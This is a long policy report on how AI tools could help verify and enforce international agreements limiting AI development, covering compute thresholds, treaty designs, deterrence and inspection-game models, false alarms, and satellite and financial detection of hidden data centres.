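# Using AI to Enforce International Limits on AI: Capabilities, Profits and Policies

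## What an agreement to stabilise AI would require

A stabilisation regime is an international arrangement that holds dangerous AI capabilities at or near an agreed level. States might halt, cap or slow the development of more capable systems, or limit which countries and companies can obtain the technology. No such regime exists yet. Researchers have published several designs, and most depend on one government being able to check what another government's computers are doing. Satellites, cryptography and human inspectors can do much of that checking without AI. But AI systems might do some of it faster or more cheaply, and might do a few things that people can't, such as read a rival's secret code and report whether it breaks the rules without revealing anything else. How much such tools could help depends on what the states agree to give up.

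### Chips, training and thresholds

Developers use specialised chips to train large AI models and to run them. Training builds or changes a model by passing enormous quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the output improves. Inference is running a finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. "Compute" means both the chips and the processing they do. Engineers count this processing in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a rule applies to a training run.

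Proposals usually control large training runs, partly because new capabilities mostly arrive through training, so a rule on training can take effect before a dangerous system exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that once a model can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control inference as well, which takes more invasive measures.

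Compute is also easier to regulate than ideas. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, note that people can track and count it, and that a handful of companies control its supply. They compare it to uranium, which nuclear inspectors account for, but identify two differences. Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, and so tell reactor fuel from bomb material, but computation leaves no physical trace, so a chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to serve customers. Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make enough material for one weapon. Nobody can estimate a breakout time for AI with much confidence, because researchers don't understand well how training compute translates into what a model can do.

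### Four designs

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have written a complete draft treaty to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the ban would cover runs as large as some that companies had already carried out by 2025. People could keep using existing models.

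A ban on large training runs would achieve little if a state could assemble chips in secret. The parties would therefore locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) If each H100 performs around 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, above which a run needs approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, above which runs are banned. So the owner of a small private cluster could fairly easily pass the approval threshold without any inspector noticing, but could hardly pass the ban threshold without waiting about two years or finding a way to combine several clusters.

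The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, which is below both thresholds. The draft would therefore ban research that moves AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. States would check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. This is conceivable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but the evidence would be much weaker than a count of chips, since ideas are easier to hide.

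An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the arrangement, possibly for decades. The authors concede that the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry would lose money, and a government could use parts of the system for authoritarian ends. The plan would also leave existing chips in place under monitoring, so a state willing to break the agreement openly could move quickly. The authors judged the plan technically sufficient if adopted in late 2025, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

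The "hardwired pause", which an interdisciplinary group of researchers proposed in autumn 2026, would instead restrict which chips factories make. Three members of the group, all professors at Berkeley, set out the idea in Mint. States would stop producing chips that can train frontier models (the most capable ones) but continue producing chips that can only do inference. One way to make such a chip is to build an approved model's architecture and weights into the circuitry, so that the owner can run that model very fast but can't practically train a new one. States would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. The professors are counting on the chip supply chain's dependence on very few companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, each of which takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship, and ASML buys its mirrors from one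 German company, Zeiss.

A chip's fixed design helps an enforcer because an inspector can examine it once, whereas the use of a general-purpose chip can change overnight. Enforcement would be harder in the years before the old chips are gone. According to the professors, a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get well beyond the current frontier, and would have to pass the whole fleet off as doing something like lucrative inference. That sounds hard, but they also say that countries might not sustain a pause without a comprehensive census of existing training-capable chips, which is the same search that MIRI's draft requires. Their estimate that a pause could last a decade or more depends on how quickly training gets more efficient.

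Production controls of this kind are unusual. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and six track production, but only two would cap it.

A milder regime would allow large training runs if the developer declared them and accepted monitoring. MIRI's draft takes this approach to its middle band, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer asks for approval, and inspectors then check that the run uses only permitted methods, for instance from a whitelist, since a novel algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. A milder regime could apply these rules at higher thresholds, with no ban on larger runs, and states might require certain safety tests before a large run continues. This would cost the industry far less than a halt, but it would be harder to inspect, because inspectors would need to see inside runs that companies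 regard as their most valuable secrets.

The last design addresses the worry that AI systems will soon do AI research on their own. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, but the letter didn't specify what pacing would involve. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a conditional version. Analysts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and people into either spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. IFP acknowledges that AI might still improve much faster under such a rule than it does today, so whether pacing stabilises anything depends on where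 the thresholds are set. The proposal is also primarily for US policy, and would become an international regime only if other governments adopted something similar.

Pacing AI development would require inspectors to determine what inference is being used for. An AI system that does research spends much of its time in inference, reading results and writing code, and the experiments it runs may be small. Even an inspector who could perfectly distinguish training from inference would not know whether the inference was for customer service or for work on the next model.

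### The assurance problem

Two governments may race each other even if both would rather hold back together, because neither can see whether the other is holding back. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse call this the assurance dilemma. As an example, they cite US Vice President JD Vance, who told an interviewer he didn't know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too.

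A little algebra shows how demanding the condition is. Let a state value mutual restraint at R, a race at D, racing while the other side holds back at T, and holding back while the other side races at S. Let p be the probability it gives to the other side's compliance. If R is larger than T and D is larger than S, restraint is the better choice when

p ≥ (D − S) / ((D − S) + (R − T)).

If R, T, D and S are, for illustration, 10, 8, 3 and −5, a state that sincerely wants the deal must still be 80 per cent sure that the other side will comply before it complies itself. Monitoring can raise p, and if it gives warning early enough for the state to restart its own programme, it also raises S. If S rises from −5 to 1, the state needs only 50 per cent confidence.

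If T is larger than R, the state would cheat even on a partner it fully trusted. Only the prospect of a loss can deter it, either a penalty or the end of cooperation it values. The Berkeley professors rely mainly on the second, because states play the game repeatedly and a state may gain little from cheating now compared with what it would lose later if the agreement collapsed.

An agreement could fail even if both sides meant to comply. Scher and colleagues expect that if states merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some, and that this could undermine the whole agreement.

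*The Closing Window* (2026) describes two crude ways to get assurance that states might fall back on if they did not trust chip monitoring. They could give each other full visibility into what their AI chips run, or they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power is out. Switching the chips off needs hardly any technology, but it gives up all the economic value of inference. The case for better verification tools is therefore partly economic, because they would let states keep using AI while proving that they aren't training more of it.

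### From declaration to response

Enforcement, in the broad sense, means everything that makes it in the parties' interest to comply. It has six steps, in which the parties declare, monitor, verify, attribute, decide and respond. A country might, for example, declare nine data centres and secretly run a tenth.

A declaration under the agreement would list sites, chips and planned training runs. An AI system could compare the list with customs records, purchase orders and electricity contracts and flag discrepancies. A well-staffed office could do the same work more slowly.

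Monitoring means collecting information about what the parties do. At the nine declared sites, the parties can cooperate on much of this, using resident inspectors or attestation, in which hardware produces a cryptographically signed statement of what it is, where it is or what it is running. Other states would have to find the undeclared tenth site through whistleblowers or national technical means, which are a state's ways of monitoring from outside without permission, such as by satellite. AI would most obviously help by searching far more imagery and records than analysts have time for.

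The next step is verification, which means judging from the information whether the country is keeping the rules. Verification can miss a violation or raise a false alarm over innocent activity, and tuning a system to avoid one error usually produces more of the other. The best evidence about a declared site includes its code, its logs and the model itself, which are what the operator least wants a rival to see. An AI inspector might solve this problem by examining the confidential material and reporting only an agreed verdict. A human inspector can't easily offer the same confidentiality, because people remember what they have read. Using an AI inspector would, however, require the parties to trust it.

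Attribution means establishing who is responsible for a violation. The tenth site might be in a third country and rented by a shell company, and its user might be a government or a firm that has hidden the site from its own government. AI could help trace ownership through financial records, but only two of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include financial intelligence.

Software can compile the evidence and estimate the probability that a country broke the agreement, but the decision to act is political, and software has no authority to make it. This step may be awkward under MIRI's draft, because the accused country could be one of only two founding members of the council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues address this in part by supporting separate verification efforts by the United States and China, so that neither has to wait for the other to agree on the facts.

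The last step, the response, is enforcement in the narrow sense. In MIRI's draft, it begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the project. AI might help catch sanctions evasion or, more dangerously, sabotage the hidden data centre. None of the earlier steps deters a country that expects no response.

### What exists in late 2026

No binding international agreement limited frontier AI as of late 2026. The accord that the White House and six American technology companies signed in September is voluntary and concerns the companies' own controls and auditors.

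The United States and China held a first AI dialogue in September within their trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The wording from both capitals, printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commits them to exchange views on risks and benefits but mentions no limits on AI. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set the next round for 27 November and that their teams had been working out the agenda, participants and topics.

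Outside experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the US and China might set up a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that even for notification, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

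Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, so the agreement does not yet give either side a way to check the other. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

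Lack of assurance may not be the main obstacle to an agreement. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays urging more caution in AI development. Leading Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong then argued against slowing down, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a report by the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development comes first and that restrictions should fall on systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred safety standards and compulsory incident reports, modelled on civil aviation. They favoured cooperation with the United States on safety, and they don't speak for the government. But if Beijing shares their view, it puts little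 value on mutual restraint, and better monitoring would not by itself produce a deal to slow down.

### Three separate questions

Whether an enforcement tool works, whether it is profitable, and whether policy can bring it about are separate questions, though people who discuss these tools tend to conflate them. A device that proves where a chip is may find customers without any treaty, because governments already want to stop chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe, would require such a mechanism on advanced American AI chips. But the device would not show what the chip's owner is computing. An agreement of the MIRI kind would badly need a tool that could satisfy a Chinese inspector that an American data centre was running only inference. Such a tool has few obvious buyers until there is an agreement, and governments may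 not want to sign one before they have seen the tool work, so somebody has to pay for its development before it has a market.

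## How much detection is needed to deter cheating

A state that would gain by cheating even on a partner it trusts will keep an agreement only if it expects cheating to cost more than it brings in. Let G be the gain from cheating, F the loss from punishment, p the chance that a cheater suffers that loss, and a the chance that an honest party suffers it by mistake. (In the discussion of assurance above, p meant one state's confidence in another. From here on it means the chance of punishment.) Cheating is worth G − pF and honesty is worth −aF, so the state complies when

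(p − a) × F > G.

If F = 100, G = 30 and a = 0.02, values chosen only for illustration, p must exceed 0.32. An inspectorate could then miss two violations in three and still deter cheating, as long as the third was always punished. Wrongful punishment raises the required p, because a state that may be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply. If a were 0.2, p would have to exceed 0.5.

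Governments may not punish the violations that inspectors detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If inspectors catch 60 per cent of violations but governments punish only half of those, p is 0.30 and the condition fails, even though the detection rate is nearly double the p that the example requires.

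Governments could try to compensate with harsher penalties, but only up to a point. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an informal essay on getting AI developers to join an agreement and obey it, calculates the limit. Honest members risk being penalized by mistake, so a developer will join only if its expected loss from mistaken penalties, aF, is less than B, the value it otherwise gets from membership. The penalty therefore has to lie between G/(p − a) and B/a. With p at 0.5 and B at 10, an error rate of 0.02 allows any penalty from 62.5 to 500. At an error rate of 0.2, no penalty works, because F would have to be above 100 to deter cheating and below 50 to keep honest members.

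### When the prize is a decisive lead

Suppose a government thinks that one secret training run could give it lasting strategic dominance, and so values the run at 95 instead of 30. Then p must exceed 0.97 to deter it, and if it values the run at 98 or more, no level of detection is enough. F may also shrink, since other states might not be able to punish a country that has already won such a lead. So p should count only the violations that inspectors catch early enough for a response. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a regime gets no warning if it discovers a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model, even though it learns that the run took place.

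Speed also matters for a less obvious reason. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that may arm in secret while a rival watches. In each period the state can pay a cost k for a chance λ of acquiring the weapon. If the attempt fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. Let S be the largest reward that the rival could offer for compliance and withdraw on discovering a breach, and let W be how much better off the state is with the weapon than under punishment. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, secret arming doesn't pay if

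[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λW − k.

With S at 20, W at 50 and k at 1, again for illustration, the rival needs to detect a secret project only 11 per cent of the time if the project has a 10 per cent chance of success each period. The required detection rate rises to 57 per cent if the chance of success is 30 per cent, and to 92 per cent if it is 40 per cent. If it is 50 per cent, even certain detection is not enough to deter cheating. A monitoring system can therefore become inadequate without getting any worse, because secret projects take less time to succeed.

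Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring were perfect and revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would be possible however decisive the weapon. If the rival spots cheating at once, the cheater gets only what it would have got by racing openly, and the deal spares both sides the cost of the race. On this view, G is mostly the value of the head start gained by cheating in secret, so early detection reduces the temptation to cheat as well as raising the chance of punishment.

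But in the model, the rival can offer concessions in exchange for restraint, and it's hard to see what anyone could offer a country that expected to dominate the world permanently. Daley thinks a country with a large enough lead would have no incentive to join, because monitoring would only weaken its advantage.

Scholars disagree about whether AI offers a gain that large. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can) would probably not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. If so, G has an upper limit. In the same volume, Karl Mueller in effect replies that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology.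 The G in the condition is the gain the would-be cheater expects, so a leader who wrongly believes in a decisive advantage is just as hard to deter as one who is right.

### Why inspections should be random

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so they must choose where to go, and the inspected state will try to guess where. Dresher and Kuhn introduced the mathematics of this problem in the early 1960s with Cold War treaties in mind, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015). If the inspector always comes, the state complies and the inspector wastes money. If the inspector then stops coming, the state cheats, and the inspector has a reason to return. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each side does best by being unpredictable.

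The probability each side chooses depends on the other side's payoffs. Keep F at 100 and G at 30, and assume that a visit always exposes a violation and never reports a false one. The state is then indifferent between cheating and complying when the inspector visits 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a visit costs the inspector 2 and that catching a violation is worth 40. The inspector is then indifferent between visiting and not visiting when the state cheats 5 per cent of the time. If AI halves the cost of a visit, cheating falls to 2.5 per cent, but the inspector still visits 30 per cent of the time. *A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) describes the classical version for an employer and a worker, in which cheaper inspection likewise reduces shirking but leaves the frequency of inspection unchanged.

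More accurate inspections can be less frequent. If a visit exposed only 60 per cent of violations, the inspector would have to come half the time to have the same effect.

Some cheating persists in this game because the inspector is always tempted to skip a visit to save its cost. A treaty could remove that temptation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who must spread a limited number of visits over a longer period. It finds that if the inspector can commit to its random schedule, the inspected party acts legally as long as visits remain. States could create such a commitment by choosing sites by lot and requiring inspectors to visit them. They could do the same inside a declared data centre by checking a random sample of its workloads. The arrangement is weakest at the end of the quota, because the inspected party can count visits and knows when none remain. Cheap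 inspection by AI would help a good deal here by allowing a much larger quota.

AI could also predict where violations are likely, so that an inspectorate can send inspectors there. This can go wrong because inspectors gather new evidence only from the places they visit. *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) studies an inspector who uses past infractions to decide when and how hard to look. If the inspector cares only about the present, the data on past infractions are worthless. But if the inspector also looks in order to learn, the need for data commits the inspector to keep looking, and infractions fall. An inspectorate with a good predictive model should therefore probably keep sending some inspectors to sites that the model ranks as safe.

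### The false-alarm problem

Suppose an AI system scans satellite images and electricity records for 10,000 sites, of which five contain hidden data centres. It flags 95 per cent of violators and 1 per cent of innocent sites. On average, it will flag 4.75 of the five violators and about 100 of the 9,995 innocent sites, so more than 95 per cent of its flags will be wrong.

Most flags are false because violations are rare, and a better detection rate hardly helps. Raising it from 95 to 99 per cent adds only about 0.2 true flags on average. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent leaves about ten false flags alongside the five true ones, so nearly a third are real. Keeping the 1 per cent rate but adding a second check with the same error rates would do better still, leaving about 4.5 real violators and one innocent site flagged. This works only if the two checks make their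 mistakes independently. Two AI systems that read the same electricity records may well both mistake the same aluminium smelter for a data centre.

If investigators clear the innocent sites before punishing anyone, a stays close to zero. But a team that could examine ten sites a month would need more than ten months to get through 105 flags, and a hidden developer might finish training in that time. Frequent scanning makes the queue longer. If the system scanned every week and its errors were independent from week to week, about 41 per cent of innocent sites would receive at least one false flag in a year.

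If governments respond to flags without investigating, the deterrence condition is harder to meet, because false alarms get honest states punished for violations they didn't commit, so those states have less to lose by cheating. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model. They note that a modest rate wouldn't change their results much, but a deal gets harder to sustain as the rate rises.

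### When more monitoring only makes more work

A real cheater can adapt, whereas the cheater considered so far has had only one way to cheat. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, models a regulator and a firm that interact repeatedly. The regulator commits to a detection technology, and the firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and sanctions the harmful conduct, the firm can stop, or it can pay to change the violation into a new form that the regulator has to detect all over again.

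When sanctions have an upper limit, the game has three Markov perfect equilibria, which means roughly that each side's strategy depends only on the current situation and is its best reply from there on. In full compliance, the firm never does harm. In "harm until recognition", it does harm until the regulator recognizes the violation, and then stops. In persistent redesign, the firm keeps changing the violation and the regulator keeps pursuing the new versions.

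AI monitoring can move the game from persistent redesign to harm until recognition, but only if the regulator invests beyond a threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator may detect and process more violations without reducing total harm. In a simplified example, a violation earns the firm 2 a month, and each redesign and its eventual fine cost 10 in total. Redesigning is profitable as long as the regulator needs more than five months to recognise the new version. If AI cuts that time from twelve months to six, the firm redesigns twice as often and still does harm every month, while the regulator has twice as many cases. If AI cuts it to four months, redesigning loses money and the firm stops doing it.

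The firm can buy AI too. If its own tools cut the cost of a redesign and fine from 10 to 4, the regulator must now recognise the new version within two months. Jin and colleagues find that the regulator must meet a higher detection threshold whenever AI makes redesign cheaper. They also find that when too few people are available to review what the AI flags, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

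The companion law article, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, develops the argument for competition law and extends it to phishing, robocalls and investment scams. Enforcing a treaty between states is a different problem, but the logic of redesign seems to carry over well. A government caught training a model in one large cluster might spread the next run over many small ones, or disguise it as inference, and inspectors would have to learn what the new version looks like. Reviewers would also be scarce, since few people are qualified to inspect a frontier data centre and acceptable to both Washington and Beijing.

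The comparison is weakest for the regulator. A competition authority chooses its own tools and is backed by courts, whereas a treaty inspectorate may use only the tools that the inspected states have accepted, and a state can expel it. States may also care more about security than money, so a penalty that works like a fine may not deter them. A competition authority succeeds if harm stops once it is recognized, but a treaty could fail in that case if the first violation produces the dangerous system. The model's predictions for spending above the threshold are therefore probably too optimistic for states. Its warning about spending below the threshold still seems sound, but a treaty negotiator can't use the model to decide how large the budget should be.

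### What monitoring gives away

Coe and Vaynman argue that the real obstacle to raising p high enough to deter cheating is what monitoring reveals, rather than what it costs. Inspections must show enough for the monitoring state to detect cheating, but not so much that it would do better to exploit what it has learned by attacking or arming. When detecting cheating requires showing more than is safe, one side or the other would break any agreement, so they make none, even though mutual restraint would leave both better off. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

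Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm that the programmes were over, inspectors had to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that had hidden the weapons work. But that office also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which was a very damaging false alarm. An AI system that learned to treat refused access as evidence of cheating would make the same mistake.

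Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft were harder to count because factories could switch between civilian and military models, and checking them would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because it didn't want France to find out how low its military stores were.

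A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but like an aircraft factory it can do permitted and forbidden work with the same equipment. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely integrated, and often identical, that verification would intrude on both military and economic secrets. Daley is less pessimistic about training compute, because it needs chips, power and cooling on an industrial scale. The two views are compatible if an agreement limits the size of training runs and doesn't try to separate military AI from civilian AI. But even a check on size could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

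Arms controllers have sometimes solved this problem by limiting what inspectors could see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then realised it couldn't accept them itself. In later talks it proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor at the exit that could tell whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. The sensor would miss some possible violations, but the American and Soviet governments both accepted it, and they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

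### Whether AI eases the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensing from outside could help, because a state that can see enough on its own doesn't need to ask for access. They credit satellites with making the first strategic arms limitation agreement (SALT I) possible after a similar American–Soviet proposal had failed in 1964. AI that reads satellite images faster than analysts can would further improve this kind of sensing. They also suggest a trusted third party that reports only whether a state is complying, which is the role people have in mind for an AI inspector.

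*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that small satellites and AI can improve monitoring without making arms control easier, because the information they produce also has harmful uses. Daley applies this concern to AI agreements. Even a series of statements saying only that a data centre has stayed within its limit could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. An analyst could combine them with data on power use, hiring and publications to estimate when the laboratory's next model is due. The inspected state must also worry about what future AI will be able to extract from records its rival keeps today.

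Daley thinks this can become a loop. A state that fears such inferences hands over less data. The rival becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the first state more fearful. A stronger monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Suppose that, on a scale of openness from 0 to 100, a monitoring state needs at least 60 and the inspected state will tolerate at most 50. Better AI cuts the need to 40, because analysts can learn more from less information. If the inspected state's tolerance stays at 50, a deal becomes possible. But if the same AI makes each disclosure more revealing and tolerance drops to 35, a deal is still impossible. Because the two sides started 10 points apart, the need has to fall by at least 10 points more than the tolerance does, and there is no general reason to expect that it will.

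A rival can already apply AI to satellite images, job advertisements and published papers, and will do so with or without a treaty. Only the additional secrets it could infer from treaty data count against an agreement, although these may be considerable if the data fill a gap in what the rival already knows. AI therefore seems more likely to ease the trade-off when it improves outside monitoring than when it analyses what an inspected state hands over.

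For data that a state does hand over, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The inspection system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. The missile sensor did something similar for a physical object. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley cautions that this doesn't show filtering would work across a whole regime against a determined state.

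Even good filtering leaves some uncertainty, and governments have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Khrushchev offered three. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but seismology couldn't determine how many inspections were enough. Opponents of a ban could argue that an explosion might be muffled in a large cavity, and supporters could reply that this would be difficult. Coe and Vaynman would say that such domestic disputes are hard to settle because inspections are dangerous to accept. Daley gives politics a larger independent role, since opponents can use any remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

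## Finding hidden data centres and diverted chips

Monitoring a rival from outside avoids much of the conflict between detection and secrecy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five ways to do this for AI: remote sensing, electricity monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and reports from whistleblowers. All five rely on traces that a hidden site leaves. Another approach is to record where each chip goes and look for any that drop out of the record. AI could help with most of this work, but least with chip tracking, which is probably the more reliable approach.

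### What a site of 100,000 chips gives off

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a government hiding 100,000 H100s at one site on the seabed, but its power figures also apply on land. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts (MW). The rest of the servers and the network would bring the total to roughly 150 MW, and denser hardware could raise it to 200 MW.

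If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the site reaches MIRI's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. A run a thousand times larger takes almost four months. To prevent even a small violation, monitors would have to find the site during construction.

Almost all of the electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the building. The research group Epoch AI's *Methodology* for mapping large data centres describes a Google building in Omaha whose seven cooling towers can remove about 210 MW of heat. The hidden site would need five to seven towers of that size. It would probably also have a substation and rows of diesel generators.

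The site would also leave a financial trail. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the chips would cost around $3 billion. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, the whole site would cost nearly $6 billion.

The government would need technicians to keep the site running, and any of them might reveal its existence. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to Teague and colleagues. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Software can handle some of them, but common repairs, such as unplugging a network transceiver and plugging it back in, are done by hand.

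### Satellite and thermal images

Satellite images range from free ones with ten-metre pixels to commercial ones with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by a combination of features: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a substation. A trained classifier could estimate the probability that a square of imagery contains such a site, or compare images from two dates and flag new construction. An analyst would then check a sharper image, but someone would still have to find out who owns the building and what is inside.

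*How to Catch a GPU* reports one test on data centres, in which Joshua Clymer's classifier found every site above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The report gives no false-alarm rate, which matters a lot when violations are rare. It also cautions that its estimate of the smallest detectable site, about 10,000 H100s, rests on this single analysis.

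The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more pessimistic. It calls automated detection of data centres "primarily conceptual", because a model would need many training images and the buildings are hard to distinguish from other industrial ones. It even doubts that analysts can find the largest data centres without already knowing where they are. Clymer's good result on a small sample doesn't show that software could find data centres across a whole country.

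Researchers have tried similar methods on nuclear sites. *Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure* (Elliott, Shields and colleagues, 2022) describes work at Idaho National Laboratory on neural networks that classify facilities in the nuclear lifecycle, along with a separate method for detecting change. The networks are explainable, so an analyst can see what led to each answer. That would be useful under a treaty, because a government would find it hard to accuse another based on an unexplained score. But a classifier that recognises reactors may still do badly on data centres.

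Better figures exist for mapping done mostly by people. Epoch AI estimates that its map covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. *How to Catch a GPU*, using earlier data, put the map's coverage at 15 per cent of frontier AI chips. The current map includes 96 data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment.

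This does not measure what share of sites could be found if a government were trying to hide them. Most of the mapped sites are in the United States, and the leads often come from company announcements, news reports and local permits. In one case, Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the area, and recognised buildings similar to some they had seen in Indiana. But the researchers mostly look for the largest sites and leave out most of those that opened before 2024, so a government that searched for every site should find more than they have.

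Once somebody has found a site, Epoch AI expects to estimate its computing power to within a factor of 1.4 about 80 per cent of the time by counting and measuring the cooling equipment in images. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. The group once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. A government could copy that design, although Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips use more power.

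Images work better for checking a claim about a known site. On 21 April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April had shown unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists found that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

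Thermal images can also show whether a finished building is running. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction, flew a thermal drone over a 50 MW unit whose cooling equipment was in place and found the roof uniformly cold, so the unit had not started up. SatVu (2025) published a satellite thermal image with 3.5-metre resolution that it says reveals activity inside a data centre in Texas. Both companies are describing their own products. The Texas site belongs to a bitcoin miner, and a monitor couldn't tell from heat alone whether the machines were mining bitcoin or training AI.

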